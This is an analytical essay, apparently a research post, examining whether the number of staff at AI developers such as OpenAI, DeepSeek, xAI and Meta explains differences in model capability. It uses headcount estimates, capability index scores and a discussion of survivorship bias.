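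"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and used it to build a better translation program. The transformer became important because much larger teams built on it with far more chips. OpenAI, for example, used over 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as the paper's eight authors had used for their larger model. A few people found the idea and tested it with little computation, but turning it into the systems that made it famous took many more people.

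### Developers since 2023

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small team that caught up with a large one. In January 2025 it released R1, which was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, the model OpenAI had released in full a month earlier. OpenAI had nearly ten times as many staff at the time.

The $5.6 million that many reports said DeepSeek had spent covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek's own report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute at both MiniMax and Zhipu, so DeepSeek's total was probably several times higher. Its parent company, High-Flyer, had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China.

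DeepSeek also had the advantage of following others. OpenAI had already shown that a model gives better answers if it learns to reason at length first, so DeepSeek knew the effort would pay off. But Meta had the same advantage, along with more people and far more chips, and its Llama 4 models disappointed many users when they were released that April. This contrast is better evidence against ranking developers by staff than DeepSeek's success alone, because it compares two developers that could learn from the same leaders at the same time.

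#### xAI

xAI began in 2023 with a team of about a dozen. Two years later its Grok 4 was briefly at or near the top of several rankings. Few AI developers have risen so fast from nothing.

xAI didn't really start from nothing, though. The Information found that it had hired at least 40 former Google employees by August 2025, including at least 19 researchers and engineers who had joined that year. They brought experience from years of work at Google, and a count of person-years that starts in 2023 misses all of it.

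xAI also spent heavily on computing. It built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in about four months in 2024 and soon doubled it. According to a Reuters report in The Korea Herald, AI took 76% of SpaceX's capital spending of $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 billion. The AI division lost $2.47 billion in the same three months, on revenue of $818 million.

Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent some of that capacity, well over four times the division's monthly revenue in that quarter. A developer that rents out so many chips probably can't put all of them to equally good use itself. xAI's rise suggests that money and experienced people can make up for a late start, but its later position suggests that chips alone don't keep a developer ahead.

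#### Meta

Llama 4 was a setback for Meta, a company with nearly every advantage. Meta entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking of chatbots, where it came second, but the version people could download ranked much lower. Meta also delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, and never released it.

Meta reorganised its AI work in the summer of 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, and recruited researchers from its rivals. In October the division cut about 600 jobs, roughly one in six. Wang told the staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Muse Spark, the first model developed under Wang, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4.

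Meta's cuts spared the group that was building the new models, and that group had been hiring. Within a few months, Meta also changed its leaders, many of its researchers and its methods, and by December 2025 it had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips. Nobody can say whether becoming smaller helped Meta, or how Muse Spark would have turned out if the 600 had stayed.

#### Laboratories without public results

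Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars but hasn't released a model or a product. The lack of releases doesn't show whether the company is succeeding or failing, because Sutskever said from the start that it would not sell anything before it had reached its goal. Investors have valued the company on its founders' records, which were built mostly at larger organisations.

The forecasting service FutureSearch lists several similar laboratories, including Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, and Reflection AI, which it says has grown to roughly 320 employees. The site is a useful starting point but not a reliable source, so that count needs checking.

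The small teams in the disruption studies may be a poor guide to such well-funded laboratories. Wu and colleagues found that among papers from 2008 to 2012 funded by major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. They suggest that funders may choose safe proposals, or that a team may feel bound by the plan it promised. Private investors may behave differently, and Safe Superintelligence has avoided early product deadlines for this reason. But a small team with billions of dollars from investors is still less free than one with nothing at stake.

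### Staff beside capability scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a more direct test. OpenAI is the best company to start with, because its models have led the index on several dates for which its headcount is roughly known. The 2024 and 2025 counts below are estimates, calculated back from 4,500 employees in March 2026 on the assumption that headcount doubled every year.

| Model | Released | Index score | OpenAI staff | Points gained per doubling of staff |
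|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 375 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 1,900 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 3,000 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 4,500 to 6,900 | 14 to 29 |

OpenAI's scores were higher whenever it had more staff. The correlation between the index and the logarithm of staff is between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the last staff figure, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the correlation between the index and the release date is 0.99. The release date therefore predicts OpenAI's scores at least as well as headcount does, and so would almost anything else that grew steadily over these years.

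The gain per doubling of staff also isn't stable. Each doubling after GPT-5 coincided with a gain at least twice as large as each doubling between GPT-4 and o1. If staff were the main cause and each doubling helped about equally, the numbers in the last column would be similar. Either something else was pushing the scores up, or additional staff became much more productive.

Comparing companies at the same date removes the effect of time. At the beginning of 2025 OpenAI had nearly ten times DeepSeek's staff, which is a little over three doublings. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, and by four months at the closest. The frontier was rising by about 15 points a year, so those lags equal roughly 5 to 9 points. Even if the difference in staff caused the whole gap, each doubling would add only 1.5 to 3 points.

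Three points is far below the 7 to 29 points in OpenAI's own history, so most of OpenAI's rise probably came from things that improved over time at several companies, such as chips and training methods. But the effect of staff could still be larger than 3 points, because DeepSeek could copy what worked elsewhere, which narrows the gap. Without other companies to learn from, its 200 people might have been years behind.

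#### Why so few points can't settle it

Explaining OpenAI's four scores by staff, compute, money and time would require estimating five unknown numbers (the effect of each factor, plus a starting level) from only four observations. Infinitely many combinations would fit perfectly, including one that attributes all of the change in scores to staff and another that attributes none of it to staff.

Adding other developers to the comparison helps less than one would hope, because official staff counts rarely coincide with a model's release and companies also differ in their data, management and talent. The main problem is that staff and compute tend to grow together, since a developer that raises money spends it on both at once. The most informative cases would be developers whose staff and compute moved in opposite directions. Meta came close in late 2025, but it changed too many other things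 at the same time.

### Reasons to think that staff matters

The people who run leading AI developers behave as if headcount matters. In 2026 Anthropic kept adding staff quickly, and OpenAI planned to. Companies that pay some employees more than a million dollars a year have a good reason not to hire people they don't need. But much of this hiring was for sales, and a company may also hire researchers just to keep them from its rivals.

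Contributor lists are stronger evidence, because they name the people who worked on a particular model. Even DeepSeek, the standard example of a small team, listed about 150 research and engineering contributors to V3. That is about 50 times the number who built AlexNet, and other recent lists also have more than 100 names. Some of these people did little, but nobody has shown that three or eight people could build a competitive general model today. There seems to be a minimum team size, probably in the dozens or low hundreds, below which a developer can't turn even a brilliant idea into a frontier model by itself.

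Above that minimum, it is hard to tell whether a larger staff causes success or results from it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Its staff then roughly doubled during 2023. The new hires joined too late to help train the original GPT-4, but the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 helped to pay for them. Comparing GPT-4's score with OpenAI's headcount at the end of 2023 would therefore wrongly credit hundreds of these hires with the model.

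Counting staff at the time of training would reduce this error but not remove it, because a developer's earlier models may already have attracted the money and recruits for its next one. The date of the count matters a great deal for Anthropic, where most of the people employed in September 2026 had joined too recently to have contributed much to models released before autumn 2025.

### The small teams nobody remembers

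AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they worked. Thousands of other small teams tried ideas in the same years, and most produced only a paper that few people read. Large failures are easier to remember. Cyc and the Fifth Generation cost so much that people wrote evaluations, histories and an obituary. Someone who collects examples from memory will therefore mostly find small successes and large failures, even if team size makes no difference.

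Suppose 1,000 teams of three people and 10 labs of 300 are working on a problem, so that each group has 3,000 people. Each small team has a 0.3% chance of a breakthrough, and each lab has a 30% chance. A lab is therefore 100 times as likely to succeed as a small team, although the chance per person is the same. On average, each group produces three breakthroughs, so a history that covered only the successes would make small teams and labs seem equally likely to succeed.

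Databases of AI companies have a similar bias. Epoch AI has no formal rule for which companies to include, but it prioritizes those near the frontier and those with the most commercial importance. A lab that achieved little is therefore likely to be missing, whether it had 20 people or 2,000, so the data can't show how often developers of either size fail.

The remedy is to list projects before anyone knows which will succeed, and then follow all of them. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum makes this possible. Two of its four large projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, were among the six frontier companies that Heninger listed in 2025. Three of the other four companies didn't exist at the time of the survey, which leaves only Meta. So at most one of the survey's 53 projects with about 15 people or fewer can have become a frontier company.

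By this test, among projects that already existed in 2020, size was a useful sign of later success, though the numbers are tiny and the survey's measure of size included past achievements.
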